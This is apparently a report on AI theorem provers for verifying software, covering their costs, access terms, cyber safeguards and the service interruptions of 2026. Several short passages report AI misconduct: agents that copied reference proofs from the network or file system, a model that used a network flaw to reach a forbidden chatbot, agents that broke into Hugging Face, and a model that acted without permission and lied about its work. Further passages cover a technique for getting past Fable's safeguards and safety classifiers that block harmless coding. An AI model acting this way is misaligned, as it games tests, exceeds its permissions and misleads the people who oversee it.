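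This process flagged 47 violated properties. Eleven pointed to real bugs, five of which had not yet been reported on GitHub. The other 36 were probably wrong guesses about what the programmers intended, so an engineer had to look at about four warnings for every real bug. That rate is tolerable if each warning includes a concrete failing case. Mistral does not say how many properties Leanstral proved, or how many it could neither prove nor refute, so the search is better evidence of its use as a bug finder than as a source of finished proofs.

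One of the bugs was the overflow from the start of this section. The library varinteger, which stores numbers compactly, computes `value + 1` when it restores a number's sign. When `value` is 2^64 − 1, the addition crashes in debug mode and silently corrupts the result in release mode. Random tests are very unlikely to hit that one input out of 2^64, but a prover finds it as soon as it tries to prove that the sum fits in 64 bits.

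Mistral also gave Leanstral a harder task with an AVL tree, a data structure that keeps itself balanced so that searches stay fast. The model proved that insertion and deletion take time proportional to the logarithm of the tree's size. It used 2.7 million tokens and had to summarise its own work 22 times. Mistral chose this example, so it isn't evidence of how often Leanstral succeeds.

Closed provers have also been tried on production code. Klaus and colleagues, from the company Runtime Verification, worked on Plonky3 and RISC Zero, which help to produce short cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. One function decides how much data to process in each round by taking the smallest of several limits. In February 2026 Aleph proved two theorems about this function: the result never exceeds the allowed maximum, and it never exceeds the distance to the final target. Aleph identified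 one of the engineers' assumptions as unnecessary for the first theorem. The second theorem needed that assumption because a subtraction could otherwise go below zero.

Four more theorems about the same function still contained `sorry` in May. Klaus and colleagues don't say that Aleph tried and failed to prove them, so its score can't be given as two out of six. From these results and some informal trials with Aleph and Aristotle, they conclude that the provers handled case distinctions, simple arithmetic and routine rewriting well. People still had to find the loop invariants, choose the specifications, and prove that the cryptographic code matched an abstract definition in a Lean library.

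At least the point about invariants is already out of date. In October EasyProver found the invariants for all six loops of the even-and-odd sorting program by itself.

Other problems in this project would have arisen with any prover. Aeneas couldn't translate generic functions, which work for many types of data, or calls to outside libraries. The engineers therefore rewrote the core of one function for 64-bit numbers only and verified that version. They describe it as equivalent to the production code, but the Lean proof covers only the rewritten version. The tools and libraries also needed different versions of Lean at first, so they wouldn't work together.

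### Obligations that no benchmark contains

A programme to verify AI systems would face all of these obligations and some more unusual ones. It might need proofs that a controller keeps a machine safe over an unlimited sequence of decisions, or that a program for checking neural certificates never accepts an invalid one. Such code often uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the results of most operations, so in 64-bit arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 isn't exactly 0.3. A theorem about exact real numbers therefore can't be relied on for the running controller until someone also proves a bound on the rounding errors.

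The benchmarks contain very little of this. Only 18 of the 600 conditions in NTP4VC involve floating-point arithmetic. AEGIS consists of single functions that keep no state between calls, and Goedel-Code-Prover handles one procedure at a time. None of the benchmarks involves neural networks.

No benchmark score covers this mixture, so a programme has to judge suppliers separately on each kind of obligation. Both open and closed suppliers can probably already handle overflow checks, array bounds and case distinctions. Explicit contracts are harder. Even a harness around a strong closed model failed to prove more than two thirds of those in AEGIS within half an hour each. Neither kind of supplier has a record that a programme could rely on for rounding errors or controllers that run indefinitely.

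The method behind AEGIS could provide one. It doesn't need experts to write each task, so a programme could run it on its own Rust code and have its engineers review a sample of the statements. The programme would first have to extend the method to code that keeps state, because most controllers do.

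## What does a proof cost from each supplier?

If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, an accepted proof costs c/p on average. For example, if a prover costs $1 per attempt and one attempt in five succeeds, an accepted proof takes five attempts and costs $5 on average.

### Why hard obligations need a spending cap

The formula underestimates the cost when some obligations are much harder than others. Suppose there are 100 obligations and each attempt costs $1. For 90 of them, half of all attempts succeed. The other ten are false, so a prover without a limit would work on them forever. If the programme stops after ten attempts on any obligation, it spends about $180 on the 90 and $100 on the ten, or $3.11 per accepted proof. With a limit of 100 attempts, it gets almost exactly the same proofs but pays $13.11 for each. The formula gives $2.22 in both cases, using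 the average success rate of 45%.

The cost per accepted proof has to include the failures. Ganguly and colleagues gave EasyProver half an hour per statement on the AEGIS benchmark, and it left almost half of the statements unproved. If every failure used the full half hour, failed searches add an average of about 27 minutes to each accepted proof.

Aleph's cost per proof rises steeply for the hardest problems. Logical Intelligence reported in January 2026 that Aleph solved 500 PutnamBench problems with a limit of $100 each, 137 more with a limit of $300, and 31 of the last 35 with a limit of $1,000. Those 31 proofs cost an average of $349.46 each, while the earlier 637 cost about $54 each. The 31 made up less than 5% of the proofs but almost a quarter of the total cost. The real difference is larger, because the company left out the cost of earlier failed attempts on 12 problems whose statements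 turned out to be wrong.

A fixed cap on steps is a crude way to decide when a prover should stop. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses its failed attempts to estimate the cost of another attempt and its chance of success, then either continues or starts again with a new set of lemmas. On a subset of PutnamBench, this agent cost 28.9% less on average than one with a fixed number of steps and solved no fewer problems.

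### Published costs on PutnamBench

PutnamBench has more published costs than any other benchmark. Several of the costs below come from a table in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026), which also reports a new run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| System | Weights | Date | Average cost per problem | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
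| DeepSeek V4 in an agent by NEAR AI | open | by Oct 2026 | $0.17 | Lwin, second-hand |
| Leanstral 1.5 | open | July 2026 | about $4 | Mistral AI, its maker |
| Claude Opus 5 in Lwin's harness | closed | Oct 2026 | $4.72 | Lwin, its developer |
| Goedel-Architect | open | by Oct 2026 | $5.80 | Lwin, second-hand |
| Minimal agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 2026 | $12.60, averaged over several benchmarks | Requena and colleagues, its developers |
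| Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | by Oct 2026 | $44.50 | Lwin, second-hand |
| Aleph | closed | Aug 2026 | $73.98 | Logical Intelligence, its maker |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | closed | July 2026 | $300 or more | Mistral AI, a competitor |

The Seed-Prover figure is the least reliable. ByteDance gave the system a budget of ten days per problem on an Nvidia H20 processor, so $300 per problem implies a price of $1.25 per hour. If the system finishes easy problems early, its average cost could be much lower. Mistral also puts Aleph's cost at $54–68, which matches the averages Logical Intelligence had published by January.

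Aleph's $73.98 is an average of costs ranging from $0.09 to $1,468.74. It includes the cost of failures, but not of attempts at 28 problems made before their statements were corrected. The figure is what Logical Intelligence spent, and Aleph wasn't on public sale in August, so a customer might pay more or less.

Mistral does not explain how it arrived at $4. If the figure covers every problem tried, each of Leanstral's 587 accepted proofs cost about $4.58. Opus 5 solved all 672 problems at a similar cost of $4.72 each. About a quarter of Opus 5's cost paid for a second copy of the model to review each finished proof. Half of its proofs cost less than $2.49 before review, and the most expensive cost $34.01. On this benchmark, a closed general model now costs about as much as the best-documented open-weight prover and a fifteenth as much as Aleph.

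If confirmed, the $0.17 result for DeepSeek V4 would change that comparison and mean that an open-weight model has solved the whole benchmark, which no system in the earlier comparisons had done. But the cost could be misleadingly low if the agent had access to published proofs. In some of his own earlier runs, Lwin found that agents had reached the reference solutions through the network or the file system and returned nearly identical proofs. He then blocked such access, but he doesn't state in his table whether the DeepSeek agent had similar restrictions.

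Costs can be far lower on easier problems. *VERITAS* (2026) reports that a proof search over 244 theorems cost $1.44 in total with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $2.25 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, or less than one cent per theorem tried. In the tests by Klingner and colleagues, two open-weight general models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, also averaged less than one cent per correct proof.

### What a larger token budget buys

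Leanstral's score on PutnamBench rises with the number of tokens it may use per attempt, but each further proof costs more. Suppose a programme starts with a small limit and reruns only the unsolved problems with a larger one, allowing eight attempts each time. Mistral AI's scores then give an upper limit on the tokens needed for each additional proof:

| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved | Still unsolved before this stage | Tokens per additional proof, at most |
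|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | 672 | 6 million |
| 200,000 | 244 | 628 | 5 million |
| 1 million | 493 | 428 | 14 million |
| 4 million | 587 | 179 | 61 million |

The calculation assumes that any problem solved under a smaller token limit would also be solved under a larger one. The smallest limit isn't worth using, because a limit of 200,000 tokens yields more proofs for the same money. At the largest limit, the last 94 proofs may each need twelve times as many tokens as those in the second row.

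Klingner and colleagues paid $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written for gpt-oss-120b, which has about as many parameters as Leanstral. At those prices, 61 million tokens would cost between $9 and $37. Even the most expensive stage is therefore cheaper per proof than Aleph's average, although Aleph also solved the 85 problems that Leanstral could not.

### Costs for proofs about programs

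Proofs about short programs are often cheaper than Putnam proofs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated 1,007 small Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all for $1,792 at list prices. The median proof cost $1.20, nine in ten cost at most $2.40, and the most expensive cost $5.67.

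They also tried nine models on ten of the theorems, with five settings for how long a model reasons:

| Model | Theorems proved, by setting | Cost per proved theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | $3.59–7.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | $2.21–2.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | $1.20–3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9–10 | $0.94–2.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9–10 | $1.00–1.32 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8–10 | $0.44–1.04 |
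| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | $0.39–0.49 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0–8 | $0.17–0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | – |

Ten theorems are a small sample, but for most models more reasoning raised the cost without producing more proofs. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten for about a ninth of what Fable cost at its cheapest setting. None of the nine models is open-weight, so the test doesn't show what Leanstral or DeepSeek would cost on the same programs.

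The harness can matter even more than the model. Lwin ran Claude Fable 5 on 100 VeriSoftBench tasks in three harnesses. In plain Claude Code, it solved 96 tasks at $1.64 per solved task. In Lwin's harness, it solved all 100 at $3.50 each, so the four extra tasks added about $48 each to the total. In the Numina harness, it solved 86 at $23.38 each. A price for Fable 5 therefore means little without the harness and its settings. These prices don't show which harness has the better design, because the limits on attempts and compilation differed.

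### A worked example with 10,000 obligations

Sending 10,000 obligations to Aleph at $73.98 each would cost a programme about $740,000. Trying Leanstral first would cost $40,000. At Leanstral's PutnamBench failure rate of 12.6%, about 1,265 obligations would then go to Aleph for another $94,000, bringing the total to about $134,000.

That total is almost certainly too low, because the obligations Leanstral can't prove will usually be harder than average for Aleph too. If each costs $349.46, like the hard group from January, Aleph's share rises to $442,000 and the total to $482,000, still well below $740,000. Trying Leanstral first costs $40,000, so it saves money if the obligations it proves would have cost Aleph more than $4.58 each on average.

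The example also assumes that software obligations cost the same as Putnam problems, that Mistral's $4 includes failures, and that Aleph proves everything it receives and charges only what it spends. With the newer figures, the choice looks quite different:

| Plan for 10,000 obligations | Model cost |
|---|---|
| All to Aleph | $740,000 |
| Leanstral, then Aleph at $349.46 per leftover | $482,000 |
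| Leanstral, then Aleph at its average cost | $134,000 |
| Leanstral, then Opus 5 at five times its average cost | $70,000 |
| All to Opus 5 | $47,000 |
| Leanstral, then Opus 5 at its average cost | $46,000 |
| Short Rust programs, all to Opus 5.5 | $13,500 |
| Short Rust programs, GPT-6 Luna, then Opus 5.5 | $4,900 |

Trying a cheap prover first is worthwhile only if it is much cheaper than the fallback system that attempts the remaining problems. Trying Leanstral first saves a lot of money when the fallback is Aleph, but hardly any when it is Opus 5. If the problems Leanstral fails to prove are expensive for the fallback, trying Leanstral first costs more than using the fallback alone.

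The last row comes from a real run in which Serbanuta and colleagues let Luna try all 1,325 theorems and gave Opus 5.5 the ones it failed to prove. Luna proved 86% of them, almost the same share that Leanstral solved on PutnamBench. The recorded cost was $643, 64% less than with Opus alone, although the cost of some Luna sessions wasn't recorded. On the theorems passed to Opus, the two models together cost only about 9% more than Opus alone. The median proof took 32 minutes instead of three, partly because of operational problems.

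A program can also choose the next step for each lemma separately. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes CoCo-Prover, which assigns lemmas to four kinds of agent based on the evidence so far. It cost up to 30.9% less than the strongest competing system on problems that both solved.

### Running Leanstral on one's own hardware

Leanstral's 119 billion parameters (6 billion of them active) take up 238 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An Nvidia H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a sensible machine needs at least two. Long attempts need more memory for context, and Klingner and colleagues needed two H200s even for the 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover, so four may be more realistic.

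In May 2026 the market rate that they quote was about $3.48 per processor-hour. Two H200s running all day therefore cost $167, or about $61,000 a year. The next table gives the number of proofs per day at which the machine costs the same as a rented system:

| Rented alternative | Cost per proof | Break-even, two H200s | Break-even, four H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph | $73.98 | 3 a day | 5 a day |
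| Opus 5 on Putnam problems | $4.72 | 36 a day | 71 a day |
| Opus 5.5 on short Rust programs | $1.35 | 124 a day | 248 a day |
| Luna, then Opus 5.5, on the same programs | $0.48 | about 350 a day | about 700 a day |

Whether two H200s can produce 36 Putnam proofs a day depends on how many tokens an average problem takes. At 10 million tokens per problem, the machine would have to process about 4,200 tokens per second continuously. This is plausible only with many attempts running in parallel, so a programme should measure the speed on its own proof obligations before buying.

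Idle time matters just as much, because each proof costs four times as much on a machine that works a quarter of the day as on one that runs all day. A programme with one large batch of obligations should rent processors by the hour and release them when the batch is done, while a steady flow of proof repairs can justify a permanent machine. Klingner and colleagues paid $0.90 per processor-hour on their own institution's cluster, a rate that would reduce every break-even point by about three quarters.

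A local prover can also reduce the bill for another model. *Magenta* compares two versions of a system on problems from AIME 2026, an American school competition. One version writes Lean with Leanstral on local hardware, and the other uses OpenAI's Codex. Both produced verified proofs for every problem. The system's separate reasoning model used about 60,000 tokens with Leanstral and about 900,000 with Codex. Leanstral made many of its repairs locally, which used electricity and processor time instead of adding fees, so the comparison doesn't show that Leanstral was cheaper overall.

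### Lean, engineers and repairs

Every supplier's proofs require many runs of Lean. At EasyProver's 0.2 seconds per call with Mathlib already loaded, the 2,538 calls behind an average Aleph proof would take less than nine minutes. If every call loaded Mathlib again, at 20 seconds a time, it would take 14 hours. For 10,000 proofs the difference is about 1,400 machine-hours against 141,000. A badly arranged Lean service could therefore cost more than the model. (For EasyProver's own model costs on NTP4VC, Ganguly and colleagues plot the distribution instead of giving an average, and leave out the three unresolved conditions.)

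Human labor may cost more than either kind of model. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends six minutes checking each statement, 10,000 statements cost $100,000, more than twice the bill for Opus 5. The $1,792 for the Rust programs excludes work on specifications. VeriContest supplied these, but Serbanuta and colleagues still had to restate them for their verifier. Larger projects also need human help during the proof. Lwin gives no standard cost for a 28,600-line Lean development with GPT-6 Astra, because an operator had to step in after technical failures and give strategic guidance.

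Over the life of the software, repairs can cost more than the original proofs. Suppose changes to the code, Lean or Mathlib break 10% of the 10,000 proofs each year for 15 years. If each repair costs as much as a new proof, the 15,000 repairs cost about $71,000 with Opus 5 and $1.1 million with Aleph. A repair should usually cost less than a new proof, since most of the old argument still works, but the number of repairs is just as uncertain as their price.

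### Free and subsidised access

Mistral AI offers Leanstral through a free interface, so the model cost of a proof can currently be zero. The announcement gives no end date for the offer. Free access helps a company win users and attention for a new model, but the processors cost more to run as usage grows. Mistral could introduce a fee or strict limits, or withdraw the service.

The licence limits how much a fee could harm users, because other companies can host the same weights and compete on price. Users of a closed system lack this protection, but competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and others also limits prices as long as several models can do the same work.

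Some research costs are subsidised too. Klingner and colleagues used a university cluster and Amazon credits, and repeating their Goedel experiments at the market rate would cost almost four times as much per hour. A multi-year budget should therefore use list prices for closed models and market rates for processors, even if the pilot project is free.

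## Who can use each supplier, and can the supply stop?

A programme can use a prover only on terms set by the prover's owner, and those terms can change much faster than the programme's software does. In June 2026, every customer lost access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. EasyProver later ran on this model.

### Four levels of access

An owner can publish a prover's weights, sell access to anyone, admit only selected customers, or keep the system to itself. In late 2026 the main systems were available as follows:

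| Access | Systems | What a programme should check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to download | Leanstral 1.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover, LongCat-Flash-Prover, Pythagoras-Prover; the general models DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 | the licence of each release |
| Interface open to the public | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Aristotle | data storage, safeguards, grounds for cutting off a customer |
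| Selected customers | Claude Mythos 5.2, Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, Aleph | who qualifies, and for what work |
| Owner only | AlphaProof, GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's internal versions of Claude | – |

Some systems have more than one level of access. Anyone can download Leanstral 1.5, and Mistral also runs it as a free online service. The public can use GPT-6 Astra for ordinary work, but according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI will at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, then widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed three versions of each. All the Fable versions were on general sale, and all the Mythos versions were reserved for approved partners.

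Aleph was not on public sale in August, although engineers at Runtime Verification had used it in February. The availability of AxiomProver and Seed-Prover 1.5 is less clear. Their makers publish results, but a programme should treat both as unavailable until it has an offer with terms.

Renting a model doesn't give a programme the harness used to get its best scores. Any company can pay for Fable, but the EasyProver harness is Amazon's software, and Ganguly and colleagues don't mention a release in the main text of their paper. A programme that wants similar results would have to build its own harness from their description.

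### Licences, terms and nationality

Leanstral's licence, Apache-2.0, is perpetual and irrevocable. Even if Mistral published later versions under stricter terms or stopped publishing models, a programme could still use, modify and share the copy it already has. However, a user who sues over patents in the licensed work loses the patent rights the licence grants. The licence puts no limits on the model's output, so a programme can train another prover on Leanstral's proofs.

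Customers of a closed model are bound by its terms of service for as long as they use it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to throttle, suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation. Terms for closed models have also commonly forbidden customers to train competing models on the output, so a programme should check each supplier's current wording.

Under such a ban, a programme that buys 10,000 proofs from a closed model may be free to ship software with them but not to fine-tune Leanstral on them. Whether a small prover for one codebase competes with a general model is a question for lawyers, and written permission is easier to get before the purchase. The programme should also record which model wrote each proof, because it can't work this out later from the Lean code.

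A user's nationality can affect access as much as the contract does. The June order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, expects that companies will have to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

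If suppliers introduce such controls, another order of this kind might cut off a British or French programme but let American customers keep their access. Access to Mythos 5 was already uneven in June. A set of American organisations regained it after the government gave its approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for other domestic and international partners.

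### Where confidential code goes

A programme that runs a downloaded prover on its own machines doesn't have to send its code anywhere. Every request to a rented model has to include the formal statement, and usually also includes the definitions it depends on and Lean's latest error messages. A harness with hundreds of child agents may send the same definitions hundreds of times. The unproved obligations are often the most sensitive part, since they show an attacker where to look for bugs.

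Anthropic stores prompts and outputs for Fable and Mythos for at least 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Automated systems scan the data for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can't read the data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can, for example when the automated systems flag something, and every access is logged. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless it has flagged the material or the law requires keeping it. For customers who rent the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the data stays in that provider's cloud.

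Some customers previously had zero data retention, under which the supplier stores nothing after answering a request. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that they objected to the new rule. Anthropic is introducing a system that would let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable for internal work with zero retention, but Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement.

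The 30-day rule doesn't apply to the Opus models, so a programme with a zero-retention agreement could use Opus 5.5, which did well on small Rust programs, without an exemption.

Zero retention limits what the supplier keeps, but the programme still has to send its code to the supplier's servers. If its rules forbid that, it needs a model with downloadable weights. A less strict programme could send general lemmas about lists or arithmetic to a rented model and keep obligations that contain product code for a local one. The programme would then lose some of the benefit of an agent that can read the whole repository.

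### Do cyber safeguards block proofs?

Suppose a program reads a length from a network packet and uses it as an index into a buffer. The proof obligation is that the index stays inside the buffer for every possible packet. The prover returns a proof if this is true, but if it is false, the prover may return a packet that makes the program read memory it shouldn't. An attacker would want that same packet. The same can happen with a firewall rule or a cryptographic routine.

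Nobody appears to have documented a case of Claude's or GPT's cyber safeguards blocking a request for a proof. But they do block some harmless work, and a few of the known examples resemble verification work.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of Astra will review code for security problems and patch them, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. Astra should therefore be willing to prove that a parser is safe, but it might refuse to write a refutation that includes a working malicious packet. Fortune (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user wants help finding and patching a vulnerability, and Astra mistakes them for an attacker. In OpenAI's tests with attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used only requests that Astra ought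 to refuse, so the figure doesn't show how often it refuses legitimate ones.

OpenAI warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity and long-running agent tasks. Long proof searches fit that description. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, which most harnesses use, the task simply stops. A harness should save every lemma to disk as soon as Lean accepts it, so that an interruption sets the search back by minutes rather than days.

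The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. A verification agent does something very similar when it reads a program, looks for conditions that make it fail, and proposes a repair.

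Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, because the company deliberately set it to pass only requests that look clearly safe. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

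This failure is fairly mild for formal proofs, since the kernel checks Opus's proof the same way, but it could still distort a trial. If Fable seems to do badly on a cryptographic library, the programme should find out how many of the answers came from Opus before concluding that the problems are too hard for Fable.

EasyProver's results suggest that such blocks are not a serious obstacle. It resolved nearly all the verification conditions in NTP4VC, half of them from C code, and the paper's main text mentions no blocked requests. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before the suspension, so most of this work was probably done under the stricter classifier. But those conditions were logical formulas that a tool had already extracted from the code. An agent that reads the C source itself might trigger the classifier more often.

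A programme that runs into blocks can apply for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for approved security work. Ordinary code review and patching known issues need no approval. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. All tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the page doesn't list Fable. Organisations have to verify their identity and, in most cases, accept data retention. They also have to replace their access keys every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys, so an unattended proof service needs to renew its credentials automatically.

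Approval covers an organisation's own code and products by default. A public programme that verifies other companies' software would probably need a separate approval for each service it offers. The target time for each approval is about one week. Approved users may still have some requests blocked, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The cheapest way for a programme to settle the matter is to send each supplier a few dozen proof obligations from its own parser or cryptographic code, including several it knows to be false, and count the refusals, interruptions and answers from a fallback model.

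### The interruptions of 2026

The table includes both withdrawals of working services and delays that affected only future models.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Cause | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US export-control order | all customers lost both models, while other Claude models kept working |
| July | Mistral's hosting of the first Leanstral | arrival of Leanstral 1.5 | users of the hosted version had to switch |
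| September | OpenAI's training and tool-using inference with its most capable models | a model reached an outside chatbot during a test | no reported loss of a released model |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra | failed safety tests | no October release |
| 12 November (proposed) | Cursor's access to OpenAI's models | SpaceX's purchase of Cursor | Cursor's users would lose those models |

The Fable suspension was the most serious for customers because it came without notice. Anthropic received the order, which took effect immediately, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and announced the same day that it had to disable both models. The letter gave no details of the security concern. In later tests, Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, which both stayed available. This is Anthropic's account of a decision it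 opposed, but it suggests that customers can't predict such an order from a model's abilities alone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, ending what Tom's Hardware called an 18-day standoff in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic restored access through its own services the next day, but customers who rented Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

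If a verification programme had 10,000 proofs, and changes to the code or to Lean broke 10% of them a year, about 49 would have broken during the 18-day suspension. Opus was still available, so the programme could have switched its harness to that model and repaired most of them for a few hundred dollars. If its only fallback had been a downloaded copy of Leanstral, and Leanstral repaired proofs at the same rate as it solves PutnamBench problems, about six would have had to wait for the suspension to end.

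So the average harm is small, but a suspension could come at a bad time. Suppose an engineer fixes a security flaw on the second day of a suspension, and the fix breaks a proof that no other model can repair. The programme then has to ship unproved code or leave a known flaw in place for more than two weeks. Steptoe, another law firm, advised its clients that nothing critical should depend on a single model.

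OpenAI's pauses mostly affected its own research. According to OpenAI, it stopped some inference in its research clusters in the summer after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, one of its models exploited a flaw in the network settings during a test and got answers from a chatbot it wasn't supposed to reach. The company suspended training of its most powerful models and planned to resume only once it was confident it had fixed the problem, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that the pause also covered evaluation and inference with tools. If such a pause extended to customers, it would stop a prover that calls Lean.

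GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model, and customers had never had access to it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that honesty was among the problems. According to The Korea Times, the model wasn't always truthful about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission. Comparator would catch a false claim to have proved a theorem, but it can't control what an agent does to other files or machines. A programme therefore needs to restrict its agents as well as check their proofs. The cancellation also shows the risk of planning around a model before its release.

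Courts may also cause delays. Florida has asked for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI, and its demands include a ban on developing new models without additional safeguards.

Cursor sells a coding tool that gives its users access to other companies' models. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end Cursor users' access to its models. A programme that reaches GPT through another company's product therefore depends on relations between the two companies. It can avoid this dependence by having a direct account with the model's owner and a harness that works with that account.

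Companies also routinely retire old models. Anthropic has not yet retired any version of Fable, and 5, 5.1 and 5.2 were all still on sale in late November. But three versions in five months is a fast pace for a programme that has to retest its harness on each one. Pinning a version, where the supplier allows it, gives the programme time to test the next one before it has to switch.

Open-weight models have the same problem when somebody else hosts them. Mistral replaced the first Leanstral's service with the new version within months, and a harness tuned to the old one would have stopped working or produced different proofs. A programme can protect itself by saving its own copy of the weights and the software that runs them before it depends on the model, and by occasionally checking that the copy still works. A link to a download page isn't enough, because the files may be gone in ten years.

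### Old proofs and new code

A checked proof remains valid after the model that wrote it becomes unavailable, so Fable going offline did not invalidate any proofs. Ganguly and colleagues point out that anyone with the same Lean environment and list of permitted axioms can recheck an accepted proof. To allow this, the programme needs to archive the statements, the proofs, and the exact versions of Lean and every library they use.

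A proof is valid only for the code as it was when the proof was written, so a rewrite such as the clamp's needs a new proof. Losing a supplier therefore does no immediate damage to finished software, but the damage grows with every change that nobody can re-prove.

New versions of Lean cause the same trouble even if the code never changes. When Ganguly and colleagues prepared the CLEVER benchmark for Lean 4.32, only 143 of its 161 tasks carried over. The other 18, or 11%, failed less than a year and a half after CLEVER was published in May 2025. The tasks did not include finished proofs, a larger share of which might break because proofs also refer to lemmas and tactics by name.

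A programme could avoid such repairs by never upgrading Lean, but it would then keep Lean's old bugs. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared with Lean's blue ticks. According to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug behind it affects every stable version up to 4.33.1, including the one EasyProver used. A release candidate for 4.34 fixed the bug.

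Newer checkers can still give some protection to an archive that stays on an old version of Lean. The programme can export its proofs as text, as Comparator does, and run current independent kernels on the export, usually without rewriting the source. New proofs should be checked with the repaired version of Lean from the start. The programme should plan for many proofs to break at once when the main codebase moves to that version.

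Those repairs are easier if the old proofs are divided into short lemmas with descriptive names, because an engineer or a weaker model can then replace only the step that failed. A 300-line proof with no intermediate claims may have to be redone from the beginning. A programme can ask for this structure when it orders the proofs, while the supplier's best model is still available.

The programme should also test its fallback supplier. Once or twice a year, engineers could take 50 proofs broken by recent changes, turn off the main supplier, and count how many the second supplier repairs within a week. A harness built around one model may work badly with another, as Gemini's outdated imports showed, and a planned test leaves time to fix such faults. If the same kind of obligation goes unproved each time, the programme can train its local prover on that kind or rewrite the code to make the proofs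 easier.

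## Does an open-weight prover make a programme independent of the laboratories?

A programme with its own copy of Leanstral can go on producing proofs even if Mistral closes down. But it may also need to improve the prover as its code and Lean change, and it may want proofs from somebody with no stake in the result. Downloading a prover helps a great deal with keeping it running, less with improving it, and only partly with the supplier's interests. Every prover rests on other companies' work:

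| What a prover rests on | Who controls it | Needed to keep the prover running? | Needed to make a better one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prover's weights | the programme, once it has a copy | yes | yes |
| A base model | mainly Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Mistral | no | yes, preferably a newer one |
| Practice problems and proofs | developers of other provers, some of them secretive | no | yes |
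| Processors | mainly Nvidia | yes, a few | yes, many more |
| A download site | Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy | no | only for new releases |

### The download site and its new owner

Leang and colleagues distribute Pythagoras-Prover through Hugging Face, a site with over three million AI models. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy the site for $12.9 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The sale is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*. The US Justice Department is asking whether the sale would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

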